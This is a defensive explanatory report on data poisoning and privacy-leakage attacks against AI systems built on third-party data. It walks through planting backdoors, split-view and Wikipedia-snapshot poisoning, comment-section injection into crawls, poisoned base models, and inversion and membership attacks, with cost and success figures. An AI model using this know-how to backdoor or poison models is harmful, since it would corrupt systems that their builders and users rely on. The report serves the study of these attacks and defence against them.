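# Data poisoning and model inversion in AI systems built on third-party data

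## The two failures and the outside parties who can cause them

Most organisations that build an artificial intelligence (AI) system do not make all of it themselves. They download a model that another group has trained, buy or collect data, ask other people to label it, and rent the computers. This is cheaper than starting from nothing and often gives a better system, but it also lets some outsiders change what goes into the system and others see what comes out. Data poisoning is an attack in which an outsider deliberately changes what goes in to alter how the trained model behaves. In model inversion and closely related attacks, an outsider uses the model's answers, its internal numbers or the messages that computers exchange during training to work out private facts in the training data.

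A system's data supply chain consists of all the outside sources of its data, labels, pre-trained models and computing, and the people who can alter or read them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The recipient is downstream.

In an invented example, a national disaster agency wants a program that uses satellite pictures of a building from before and after an earthquake to grade the damage as none, minor, major or destroyed. The agency downloads a base model for satellite images from a public website. It buys new imagery from a commercial vendor and takes building outlines and damage labels from a map that volunteers edit. It also has inspection records, which contain addresses and the state of people's homes. Two partner agencies hold similar records,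 and the three share rented processors to train one classifier together. Once the classifier works, the agency opens a public service where anyone can submit a pair of pictures and get back a grade with confidence scores.

### How a model depends on its examples

The classifier is, underneath, a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The formula takes in pixel values, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends in four scores, one for each grade. Weights that start at random give worthless scores. Training improves them. A program runs a labelled example through the formula, compares the scores with the label, and puts a number on the error, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes, one per weight, is the gradient. The program moves each weight a little way against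 its slope and goes on to the next examples, many thousands of times over. For a batch of *n* examples, one step is

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where gᵢ is the gradient for example *i*, and η (the learning rate) is a small number that sets the size of the step.

That line shows how both failures can happen. Every example contributes a term to the sum, regardless of whether its label is true or who supplied it. Each term also carries information about its example. In the simplest model, a single weighted sum, the gradient for one example is the example's input values multiplied by one number that depends on the error. Bigger models scramble this information much more thoroughly, but they do not reliably destroy it, and some of it ends up in the weights.

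Nobody can find a planted behaviour or a memorised record by opening the model file and reading it, because neither is stored in one place. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, explains in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) that ordinary software keeps sensitive information at particular memory locations, whereas a neural network spreads what it has learned across all its weighted connections.

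A base model is a model that someone else has already trained and that a user adapts by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The agency's base model can already tell roofs from roads, so a few thousand labelled buildings may be enough to teach it damage grades. But fine-tuning starts from the base model's existing weights, including anything its makers or their suppliers put there. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) compare the result to a "blended soup", because it is hard to tell from the fine-tuned model alone which earlier model produced which behaviour. They also describe cases in which the downstream builder can do nothing to undo a change made upstream. The agency therefore gains more from checking the base model before fine-tuning than from the same effort afterwards.

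### Data poisoning, by aim

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. Accidental labelling mistakes affect the model through the same training process, but an attacker chooses which data to alter based on the result they want.

The crudest aim is to make the model worse in general. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, gives label flipping as a common technique. The attacker swaps the labels on some of the examples, which distorts the boundary that the model draws between classes. In the agency's case, a few hostile map accounts could mark collapsed houses as sound. If that seriously harms the model and the test labels are correct, accuracy on the agency's test pictures falls and somebody asks why.

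A targeted error is harder to spot because the attacker changes the model's answers only on certain inputs. For example, the model might label every damaged building in one district as undamaged, so that the district gets no relief money. If the test set has 10,000 buildings and 50 of them are in that district, getting all 50 wrong lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, which looks like noise.

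The remaining aim is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word or a pattern. Smith and Ingram reproduce the standard illustration, from a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which a model classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign has a yellow square on it. For the damage classifier, the trigger might be a tarpaulin of a particular colour on a roof. Ordinary test pictures do not contain the trigger, so the model passes its tests. The attacker needs access twice, first to plant the association in training and later to present the trigger to the finished model. The attacker can do the second through a public prediction service or by putting the tarpaulin on a roof.

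Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They measure the amount of tampering by the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, or the poison rate, which is the share of the training set that is poisoned. A training set of 20,000 examples with 200 bad labels has a poison count of 200 and a poison rate of 1%.

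Two other attacks are easy to confuse with data poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and alters an input to the finished model. In a well-known example, adding faint noise to a picture of a school bus makes a model classify it as an ostrich. In the second attack, someone with access to the stored weights edits them directly, without any poisoned examples. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of this risk when models pass between organisations or sit in storage between stages of work. This is model tampering rather than data poisoning, but it still leaves the agency with a backdoor, so the agency's inventory has to cover both tampering and poisoning.

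### Model inversion and three attacks that people mistake for it

Writers often use "model inversion" for any leak of training data. Smith and Ingram, for example, describe inversion attacks in a caption as a way of stealing training data. This loose usage matters in practice because four different attacks need different kinds of access and give the attacker different things, and a model can resist one but not another.

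Model inversion proper uses a model's outputs or weights to infer hidden attributes of people in its data, or to reconstruct typical training inputs. Smith and Ingram's example is a 2015 attack by Fredrikson and colleagues that recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. Such an attack changes an image's pixels to raise the model's score for a given person, until the score stops rising. The result is something like a composite of that person's face as the model represents it, and it need not match any one photograph in the training set. When a class is one person, such a composite is enough to cause harm. In the damage classifier, the class "destroyed" covers thousands of buildings, so this kind of inversion would produce a generic ruin that would be no use to anyone.

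Inferring an attribute is more worrying for the agency. Suppose the classifier also used a field from the inspection records, such as whether the house was occupied. A person who knew everything else about a house, including its grade, could try both values and see which fits better. People disagree about how to classify this harm. If occupied houses generally differ from empty ones, the guess works just as well for a house that was never in the data. In that case, the model has revealed a general pattern among houses rather than a particular record.

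Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker usually sends the record to the model and looks at the confidence scores, since, as Smith and Ingram explain, higher confidence often indicates that the model trained on it. Revealing that a record was included can be harmful in itself. For example, if the agency trained only on houses whose owners had asked for an inspection, finding that a house was in the data reveals that its owner asked for one.

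Training-data extraction makes a generative model reproduce text or images it memorised from its training data. The damage classifier returns only four scores, so this attack does not apply to it. The attack would become possible if the agency fine-tuned a language model on its inspectors' notes.

Gradient inversion happens earlier, during training. In federated learning, each participant keeps its own data and sends only model updates, which are gradients or sums of them, to a machine that combines them. This is more private than publishing the records, but each update is computed from the participant's data, and gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from it. The attacker has to see the updates, so the risk comes from the partners or whoever runs the machine, not the general public.

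One of these attacks can also serve as a step in another. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites earlier work by Carlini and colleagues that reduced extraction to membership inference. The attacker has the model generate many candidate passages, then uses a membership test to pick out the ones that came from the training set.

### Why one assessment should cover both

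Wang and Luan classify attacks by whether they run from data to model, as poisoning does, or from model to data, as inversion, membership inference and extraction do. They also group jailbreaks, prompts that get a finished model to break its safety rules, with poisoning, but jailbreaks are outside the subject here because they can work without any wrongdoing by a supplier. For the agency, the same division is about permissions. Poisoning depends on who can write to the system's inputs, and model-to-data attacks depend on who can read its outputs, including gradients and stored weights.

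The same outside party can often cause both failures, though many organisations treat poisoning as a security matter and leakage as a privacy matter and assign them to separate teams. A partner agency that sends in updates can use them to poison the model, and it can also study what it receives back in each round. The operator of the rented processors may be able to do both as well. Wang and Luan also cite results in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, so a team that looked only at leakage and assumed clean training data could underestimate the leakage. But they mention another study in which a planted backdoor made it harder to steal a working copy of the model.

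### How much of a real system comes from elsewhere

It is fairly ordinary for a small project like the agency's to involve so many outsiders. Hopkins and colleagues describe how early machine learning took place inside single organisations, from data collection to final evaluation. Researchers could later use open datasets such as ImageNet instead of assembling their own, pay strangers to label data through services such as Mechanical Turk, and adapt existing models to new tasks instead of training from scratch. General-purpose models sped all of this up after 2022. Their example is a healthcare app that summarises doctors' visits, for which one organisation makes the language model, a second fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data. They regard the trend as healthy on the whole, a sign of specialisation, and there is no reason to disagree.

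Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. The resulting map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. It misses private deals and is densest around the large providers, so it could help the agency learn about the maker of its base model but probably not about a regional imagery vendor. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and traced large family trees from base models to their fine-tuned descendants.

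*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) audits the dependencies of four openly documented language-model releases, Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. Its program reads a release's papers, model pages and code, lists every model or dataset that shaped the release, and then repeats the search for each of those. Between 75% and 82% of the verified dependencies came from outside the developer's own organisation, and some chains ran to eight steps. Only 28 of the 1,654 verified links were direct inheritance of weights. In another 350, something upstream, most often another model, had generated, filtered or otherwise processed the training data. A simple question such as "which base model did you use?" would miss these links.

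In one of their chains, the page for SmolLM3 lists a mathematics dataset, FineMath, among its sources. The web pages in FineMath had been filtered by a classifier trained on quality ratings from a Llama model. Llama's ratings therefore helped determine SmolLM3's training data, but the SmolLM3 page does not name Llama. There is nothing sinister in this instance, but an attacker who could influence the ratings would also have influenced the training data. In several cases the developers had not known about the dependencies that the audit found. A language model checked each link against its cited evidence, so a few may be wrong. Omitted links are almost certainly the larger source of error, since the program could find only what somebody had published, and these four releases are among the best documented anywhere.

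Ordinary applications disclose far less. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face. Of these, 2,008 named their models, and only 308, about 8% of the total, directly mentioned their datasets.

People responsible for AI systems seem to know how little of their supply chains they can see. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), reports that 78% of survey participants came from organisations with limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains. The survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so 78% is about 14 people, all of whom chose to attend a workshop on the subject. That sample is too small and self-selected to support a claim about industry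 as a whole. The result is consistent, though, with what Hopkins and colleagues would predict, which is that a builder typically knows its direct suppliers, sometimes knows their suppliers, and has no view of the whole network.

### The first task: an inventory

Before the agency tests anything, it needs a list of what it depends on, which includes more than the training data. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) lists seven data components: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, the interfaces through which programs query a model, and the ready-made kits that developers build into apps. He argues that policymakers focus on one component at a time, some years ago the quantity of training data and lately the theft of weights, and leave the rest exposed. The same risk applies to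 a single project, where people most readily forget the testing data. Sherman doesn't cover computing, so the agency has to add its rented processors to the list.

He also explains why encryption and access controls are not enough. Official security guidance covers these measures well, and they can stop people tampering with data after the agency has collected it, but they don't help if the data was bad before collection. A checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) has the same limit. It can prove that the agency received what the supplier sent, but the supplier may have sent poisoned data. The agency would like provenance for every component, meaning a verifiable record of where it came from and who changed it, but will rarely get a complete one.

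The table fills in the inventory for the invented agency. The entries are judgements about that one case, so another system would need its own entries.

| Component | Who can alter it, and when | Would the agency notice? | Who sees data, gradients, weights or outputs | What harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its makers and their suppliers, before release; anyone who can replace the file on the website, until download | A swapped file, yes, if the makers publish a checksum; a backdoor from the original training, probably not | Anyone can download the original weights; the makers see no agency data unless the download runs hidden code | A backdoor or targeted error that may outlast fine-tuning |
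| Bought imagery | The vendor's staff or an intruder in its systems, before delivery | Large edits, perhaps, by comparison with another vendor's pictures; small ones, unlikely | The vendor sees the images and which places the agency orders | Wrong grades for chosen places; planted triggers |
| Volunteer map labels | Anyone with an account, until the agency copies the map | Open vandalism, often; a few plausible edits, unlikely | Everyone sees the labels, which are public anyway | General degradation or a targeted error; almost no privacy harm |
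| Inspection records | Staff of the agency that holds them, before and during training | In its own records, yes, if it logs edits; in a partner's, no | Each agency sees its own records | Exposure of households; local errors |
| Partners' updates | Either partner, in every round of training | Only if an update looks very unlike the others | Whoever combines the updates sees gradients; all three agencies see the shared weights | Poisoning of the shared model; gradient inversion of inspection records |
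| Rented processors | The cloud company's administrators, or an intruder, throughout training | Rarely, from inside the rented machine | Potentially data, gradients and weights together | Any harm in this table |
| Training software | Maintainers of each package, or someone who takes over an account, at each update | A later change, yes, if the agency fixes versions and checks them; a version that was bad from the start, no | The code handles everything that passes through it | Silent edits to data; theft of records |
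| Test pictures and labels | The same people as for imagery and labels, if the sources are the same | No: the test would agree with the poison | Agency staff, and the suppliers | False reassurance about every other row |
| Finished weights | Anyone with write access to the storage, after training | Yes, if the agency signs the file and checks the signature before use | Anyone with read access to the storage | A late backdoor; leakage attacks with no limit on attempts |
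| Public prediction service | The agency's operators; the public too, if the agency later trains on what users send in | Odd patterns of queries, if it keeps logs | Everyone sees grades and confidence scores | Membership inference; model inversion; a place to submit triggered pictures |

Some rows deserve more effort than others, and the columns help to rank them. For poisoning, the agency can ask how many people could make a change, whether it would notice, and how bad the worst result would be. The volunteer labels belong near the top because many people can change them, and so does the base model because a change to it is likely to go unnoticed. The agency can check the labels by sending inspectors to a sample of buildings and comparing their findings with the map. It has no such ground truth for the base model, and that row is partly guesswork because even the makers may not know everything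 that went into the model. A sensible rule is to count "don't know" as "no" in the column about noticing, and to record how many steps back the agency was able to look.

The agency should fix the test pictures first, because they are a small item and easy to fix. Its staff could grade several hundred buildings from the agency's own visits and keep those results from every supplier. Until they do, the agency can learn very little about any of the other rows from a good test score.

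The order is different for leakage. The volunteer labels come last because they are already public. The agency has to protect the inspection records, so the risk depends on who can see something computed from them and how close that is to the raw records. The public service has by far the most users, but each sees only a grade and a few scores. Perhaps a handful of people can see the gradients on the machine that combines the partners' updates, but gradients are much closer to the raw records. Which of these is worse depends on how far the agency trusts those few people and on how much an attacker can recover from each kind of output, which the agency can measure. If the records are too sensitive to rely on trust, the agency can train with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training.

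The agency should examine the base model, the imagery and the labels before it trains, because they are hard to separate afterwards. It can only monitor the partners' updates and the processors during training, so it has to arrange the logs and contract terms beforehand. It can test the prediction service once there is a model, but must do so before the public has access, because it cannot take back answers already given out.

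## How poisoned data gets into a training set

Most experiments on data poisoning begin with the poisoned examples already in the training set and measure how much harm they do. A real attacker has to get them there first, usually without any access to the developer's computers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that someone with little money, ordinary skills and no inside information could do this, both of which rely on web pages changing. Poisoned data can also come in through comment sections, hired labellers and the public sites where people share datasets and models. All of these routes matter to the disaster agency even if it never collects web pages itself, because the makers of its base model may well have done so.

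### Expired web addresses

Some of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption. Publishing the pictures would mean storing several hundred terabytes and taking on copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainers publish only the list, and users download the pictures from the original sites. The picture at an address can change after the list is made. The curator may have seen a dog there in 2021, but a developer who uses the same address two years later gets whatever the site sends that day. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

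The attacker has to control some of the addresses on the list. People rent domain names and sometimes stop paying, and then anyone can register the lapsed name and put new pictures at the old addresses. This is legal and cheaper than breaking into websites, which would also work. The attacker can't add addresses to the list or change the captions, but can read the list and pick domains whose captions suit the purpose.

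To see how much of each dataset was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets four times, from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it. They left out domains that speculators were holding for resale, and ranked the rest by images per dollar. According to the paper's text, 1,000 dollars would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The paper's table gives somewhat lower minimums for the same datasets, from 0.01% to 0.61%, so the range is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. At July 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M.

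Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. When COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that were cheap to buy, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so the researchers also checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error to every request and logged the requests for a year. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also tested whether an attacker could do harm by changing only the images and leaving the captions as they were. After they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, the attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time.

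They found no sign that anyone had done this. In one dataset for which they had the original pictures, they looked for domains with both a new owner and new content. They found one among the domains with more than ten images, and its owner was serving advertisements. They found nothing in a similar search of LAION-400M.

People still quote the 60-dollar figure, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, but it is based on domains and prices from 2022 and 2023. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets now come with hashes, which serve as checksums for the individual pictures. The most popular download tool can check them if the user turns that option on. However, three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the warning, had no hashes, and 1,000 dollars would have bought at least 0.01% or 0.02% of each. The agency should therefore ask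 the makers of its base model which list they used, when they downloaded the pictures and whether they checked the hashes. The dataset's name alone is not enough, because two developers can use the same list and end up with different pictures.

### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Split-view poisoning requires lasting control of a web address, but an attacker can poison Wikipedia data with an edit that lasts only a few minutes. Anyone can edit most articles, and volunteers usually reverse vandalism quickly. However, Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers train on the periodic copies it provides of the whole encyclopedia. If the copying program reaches an article between a malicious edit and its reversal, the malicious version stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning because the attacker edits the article just before the snapshot.

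An attacker can predict roughly when a Wikipedia snapshot will copy a given article. When researchers studied the English Wikipedia, it started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process took nearly a day and copied articles in order of their identification numbers, at a steady pace, with its progress publicly visible. An article copied nine hours into one snapshot would therefore be copied about nine hours into the next. Most of the researchers' predictions fell within about half an hour of their best estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by about half an hour.

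"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot used for training. The estimate combines predictions of when each article will be copied with data on how long bad edits last before they are reversed. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. The researchers calculated the estimate from public records and did not test it by making edits.

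The attack costs almost nothing, and the main obstacle is Wikipedia's own policing. Anyone who edited thousands of articles in one day would run into rate limits and bans, so nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. But the 6.5% estimate assumes only one attempt per article. An attacker who cared about a single article could keep trying, and a targeted attack may need only a few articles. A delay before each snapshot becomes final would give volunteers more time to catch the edits.

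Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets than the English one because their snapshots finish sooner and run more predictably. Of the 35 other languages the researchers could analyse, 22 were more exposed than English, with a median estimate of 8.2% across the group and a maximum of 25.3%. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, for lack of other text.

For a large English model, Wikipedia matters less as a route for poisoned data than it used to. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words Google used to train BERT, an early language model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training set of the Olmo 3 models.

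### Comments on other people's pages

Nearly all of the Dolma 3 corpus comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language-model developers use. Graf and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get text into such a corpus by leaving comments on ordinary websites. The attacker owns no domains and knows nothing about the crawler's schedule. They need only software that fills in comment forms, like the software spammers already use.

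Getting a comment onto a page is only the start, because developers throw away most of what a crawler brings back. Graf and colleagues split the chance of success into stages:

chance of inclusion = chance that the page takes comments × chance that the comment survives text extraction × chance that the page passes the filters

For the first factor they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they put their own text in place of existing comments in archived pages and ran a standard program that strips out menus and other clutter. The comment was still there 71.9% of the time. They then applied Dolma 3's filters, which remove pages by fixed rules, by language and by a quality score, and 5.5% got through all of them. So

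0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives the share of attempted pages that reach the final corpus as 0.15%, but the published factors multiply to 0.13%. An earlier experiment found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get that many into the final corpus. The table shows what happens to those pages.

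| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes the fixed rules | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the loss comes at the first stage, which takes the attacker little effort because software can skip pages without a comment section. The attacker would therefore post about 6,400 comments rather than 190,000. If the other rates held, an attacker who also skipped pages that weren't in English, which are easy to recognize, might need only about 2,600.

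Other factors would raise the number. The 3.4% figure covers pages that show comments, many of which don't accept them from strangers. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) had a form that worked without an account. If those pages survive the filters at the same rate, the attacker would have to look through about 820,000 pages to find enough open forms, though the number of comments to post would stay the same. The estimate also leaves out spam filters and moderators, and it assumes that the crawler returns while the comment is still up. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves, to avoid posting on other people's sites, so their results don't show how many of 6,400 automated comments would still be online a month later.

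An attacker who commented on every page in Common Crawl that allows it could poison 0.13% of the crawl, which is more than Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. That would be a much bigger operation than planting 250 documents.

The comment's content also affects whether the poison reaches the training set. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages more cleanly before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this with one such model, claims that one company was better than its competitor survived in 65.3% of documents, a backdoor trigger in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore remove most odd-looking triggers but let most false or slanted claims through, since a competent paraphrase keeps the meaning.

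Automated advertisements failed as another way to get poisoned text into training data, even though an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites whose owners never see the advertisement beforehand. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before the reader's browser runs the script that auctions the space and fetches the winning advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots from Common Crawl and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, which filled most of the slots. But the text extractor missed 75.9% of the advertising units because they were in frames from other sites, which the browser keeps separate from the page. A few slots did contain readable text, but all of it was stray code or links that Google had generated. These results cover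 only automated advertising. A sponsored article is part of the page's own text, so it would not face this barrier, although the attacker would have to get it past the publisher.

### Datasets, labels and base models from strangers

An attacker can skip the web crawl by publishing a poisoned dataset and waiting for someone to use it. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or write captions for them. The attacker changes only the pictures and leaves every caption correct, so a reviewer who compared the two would find nothing wrong. An image generator redraws the most important part of each picture so that it still looks natural to a person but carries traces of the trigger. Across four models, the attack success rate was over 80%, and the models still worked normally with clean pictures.

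Uploading a dataset is easy, but making one that people want is harder. The experiment doesn't measure that difficulty, because it assumes that the victim has already downloaded the data. Attracting users may not be very hard in a specialist subject with only two or three public datasets.

Paid labellers are in a different position because the developer asks them to contribute. Each controls only their own answers and is paid for them. The risk extends beyond captions and categories to chatbot training, where developers pay people to rate a model's answers and then train it towards the highly rated ones. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoned data affected this kind of training too.

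The usual safeguard is to give each item to several people and take the majority answer. Suppose that three people label each item, that a share q of the workforce is hostile, and that the hostile labellers all give the same wrong answer while everyone else is right. If the platform hands out items at random, the share of wrong labels is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

If three people label each item and the majority label is kept, a workforce that is 5% hostile gets only about 0.7% of labels wrong, compared with 5% if one person labels each item. This protection depends on the labellers being independent and unable to choose their items. It is much weaker if one person runs several accounts, and there is no protection if the attacker is a contractor who employs all three labellers.

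A poisoned base model gives the attacker the most control. The attacker trains a backdoor into a model and uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face. They don't have to pay for training from scratch, because they can fine-tune a good model that somebody else has released. They also run the training themselves, so they face none of the obstacles on the other routes, such as crawlers, filters and second labellers. The user downloads only the finished weights, so even a perfect check of the user's own data would miss the poisoned examples.

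The attacker still has to get people to choose the model. They can give it a name very close to a trusted one, take over a trusted account, or release something useful, such as a smaller version of a popular model that runs on cheaper computers. For the agency, a lesser-known copy of a well-known satellite model is a bigger risk than the original, even if the two have identical test scores.

The backdoor also has to survive the user's fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors from the first stage of training lasted through later fine-tuning and safety training, and others in which they carried over to new tasks. Users therefore can't count on fine-tuning to clean a model. In the model family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced, one compromised model could also affect many models derived from it, even though their makers had done nothing wrong.

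### What real campaigns have achieved

Several groups have deliberately tried to get AI developers to collect bad data. Their aims are often public, but their effect on trained models is much harder to establish.

Poison Fountain is a project started in January 2026 to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to its website, as quoted by Futurism. Website owners who support the project hide links in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of faulty code and text. A source inside the project told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies, a claim that is hard to verify.

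In *Poison Fountain*, a forum discussion started by the user atomic128, one participant posted what they described as a sample. It is a short satellite geometry program that gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too high, and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it. Someone skimming the code could easily miss both errors. Others in the discussion predicted that AI companies would filter out such material without much trouble.

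Zhang and colleagues tested that prediction on one public set of filters for code. They found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples, yet 93.6% of the samples passed, almost the same as the 95.0% for real code from GitHub. The poisoned code is well formed, which is what the filters check. Large companies may have better filters, but they don't publish them.

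Some of this material has reached the archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. The addresses belonged to Poison Fountain and to tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. One tarpit page had also got into FineWeb, a finished training set. The 564 documents are not comparable to the 250 that planted a backdoor, because those 250 all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain generates a different error each time and aims at general damage. The presence of its output in a public archive is not evidence that it has made any model worse.

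Nightshade is an older tool, which researchers built for artists who don't want companies to train on their work. It makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator learns the wrong thing from it. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 100 such pictures can corrupt what the generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a given prompt, and that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. They also cite later work in which protections of this kind weakened once developers adapted their training or enlarged the pictures. The experiments and download count don't show whether any commercial model has trained on enough treated pictures of one subject to corrupt its output.

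The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, has had the most attention. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported an audit of chatbots. Sadeghi, who co-wrote it, has since said that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. Many people took the result as proof that the network had poisoned training data.

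A chatbot that repeats a false story may have learned it in training, in which case the story is in the model's weights. It may also have searched the web after the user asked and summarised a page it found, which leaves the weights unchanged. Repeating the story therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot learned it in training. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training, but the article quotes NewsGuard describing an attack on the "retrieved data" of chatbots. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, explains that a chatbot's operator can block a bad site from its searches but has no comparable remedy for something the model learned in training.

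Two stories from 2026 show how easily people confuse poisoned training data with poisoned search results. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the article's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a search, because 24 hours is far too short for training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit campaign that once got an AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was probably retrieval too, since search summaries are built from search results.

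The network's intentions are also uncertain. The researchers who named the tactic "LLM grooming" wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots and found little evidence of grooming. They attributed the references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in the available information. If hardly any reliable sites have covered a rumour, a search for it brings up the sites that spread it. Their study was small, so it weakens the grooming explanation without ruling it out.

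DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's material and describes training data as already compromised. An audit of the archive can't establish that, because a page in Common Crawl still has to pass each developer's filters. In Graf and colleagues' test, fewer than one in ten of the pages with comments did. Fluent news articles may well pass more often, but confirming that would require checking the finished training sets, which most companies keep private.

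An outsider can test where a chatbot got a claim by turning off web search. If the chatbot stops repeating the claim, the claim came from retrieval. If it continues, and the story predates the model's training cutoff, the model probably learned the claim in training. That still wouldn't show that the Pravda network was the source, because Russian state media and many other sites had published the same stories.

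## How much poisoned data is enough to do harm

Researchers have shown that 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model, and in the largest such model they made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Diluting poisoned data with clean data protects a model against some attacks, but it gives little protection against a backdoor, because the clean data contains almost nothing related to the behavior the attacker is teaching.

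### How a model learns a backdoor

If the poison rate is ε, the average loss over the training set splits into two parts:

L(w) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(w) + ε × L_poison(w)

Here w stands for the model's weights. Even when ε is around one in a million, the second part can still affect the weights, because some changes to them lower the poisoned part without raising the clean part.

Suppose the trigger is a nonsense word that never appears in the clean text. Some changes to the weights affect only what the model produces after that word. These changes barely alter the loss on clean examples, so the clean examples supply no gradient against them. Each poisoned example adds a small gradient in favour of them, and these gradients all point the same way.

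Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, work out how far a little poison moves the weights from their best clean values. For a single weight their result comes to

shift ≈ −ε × g / h

where g is the slope of the poisoned loss at that point, and h is the curvature of the clean loss, meaning how sharply it climbs when the weight moves away from its best value. A tiny ε can still cause a large shift if h is tiny too. For a weight that matters only after the trigger, h is close to zero.

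The formula describes where the weights would settle if training went on long enough. In such a flat direction they probably never settle, and the shift is roughly the sum of the updates from the poisoned examples so far. Ten times as much clean data adds many training steps, but few of them undo those updates. That would explain why a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

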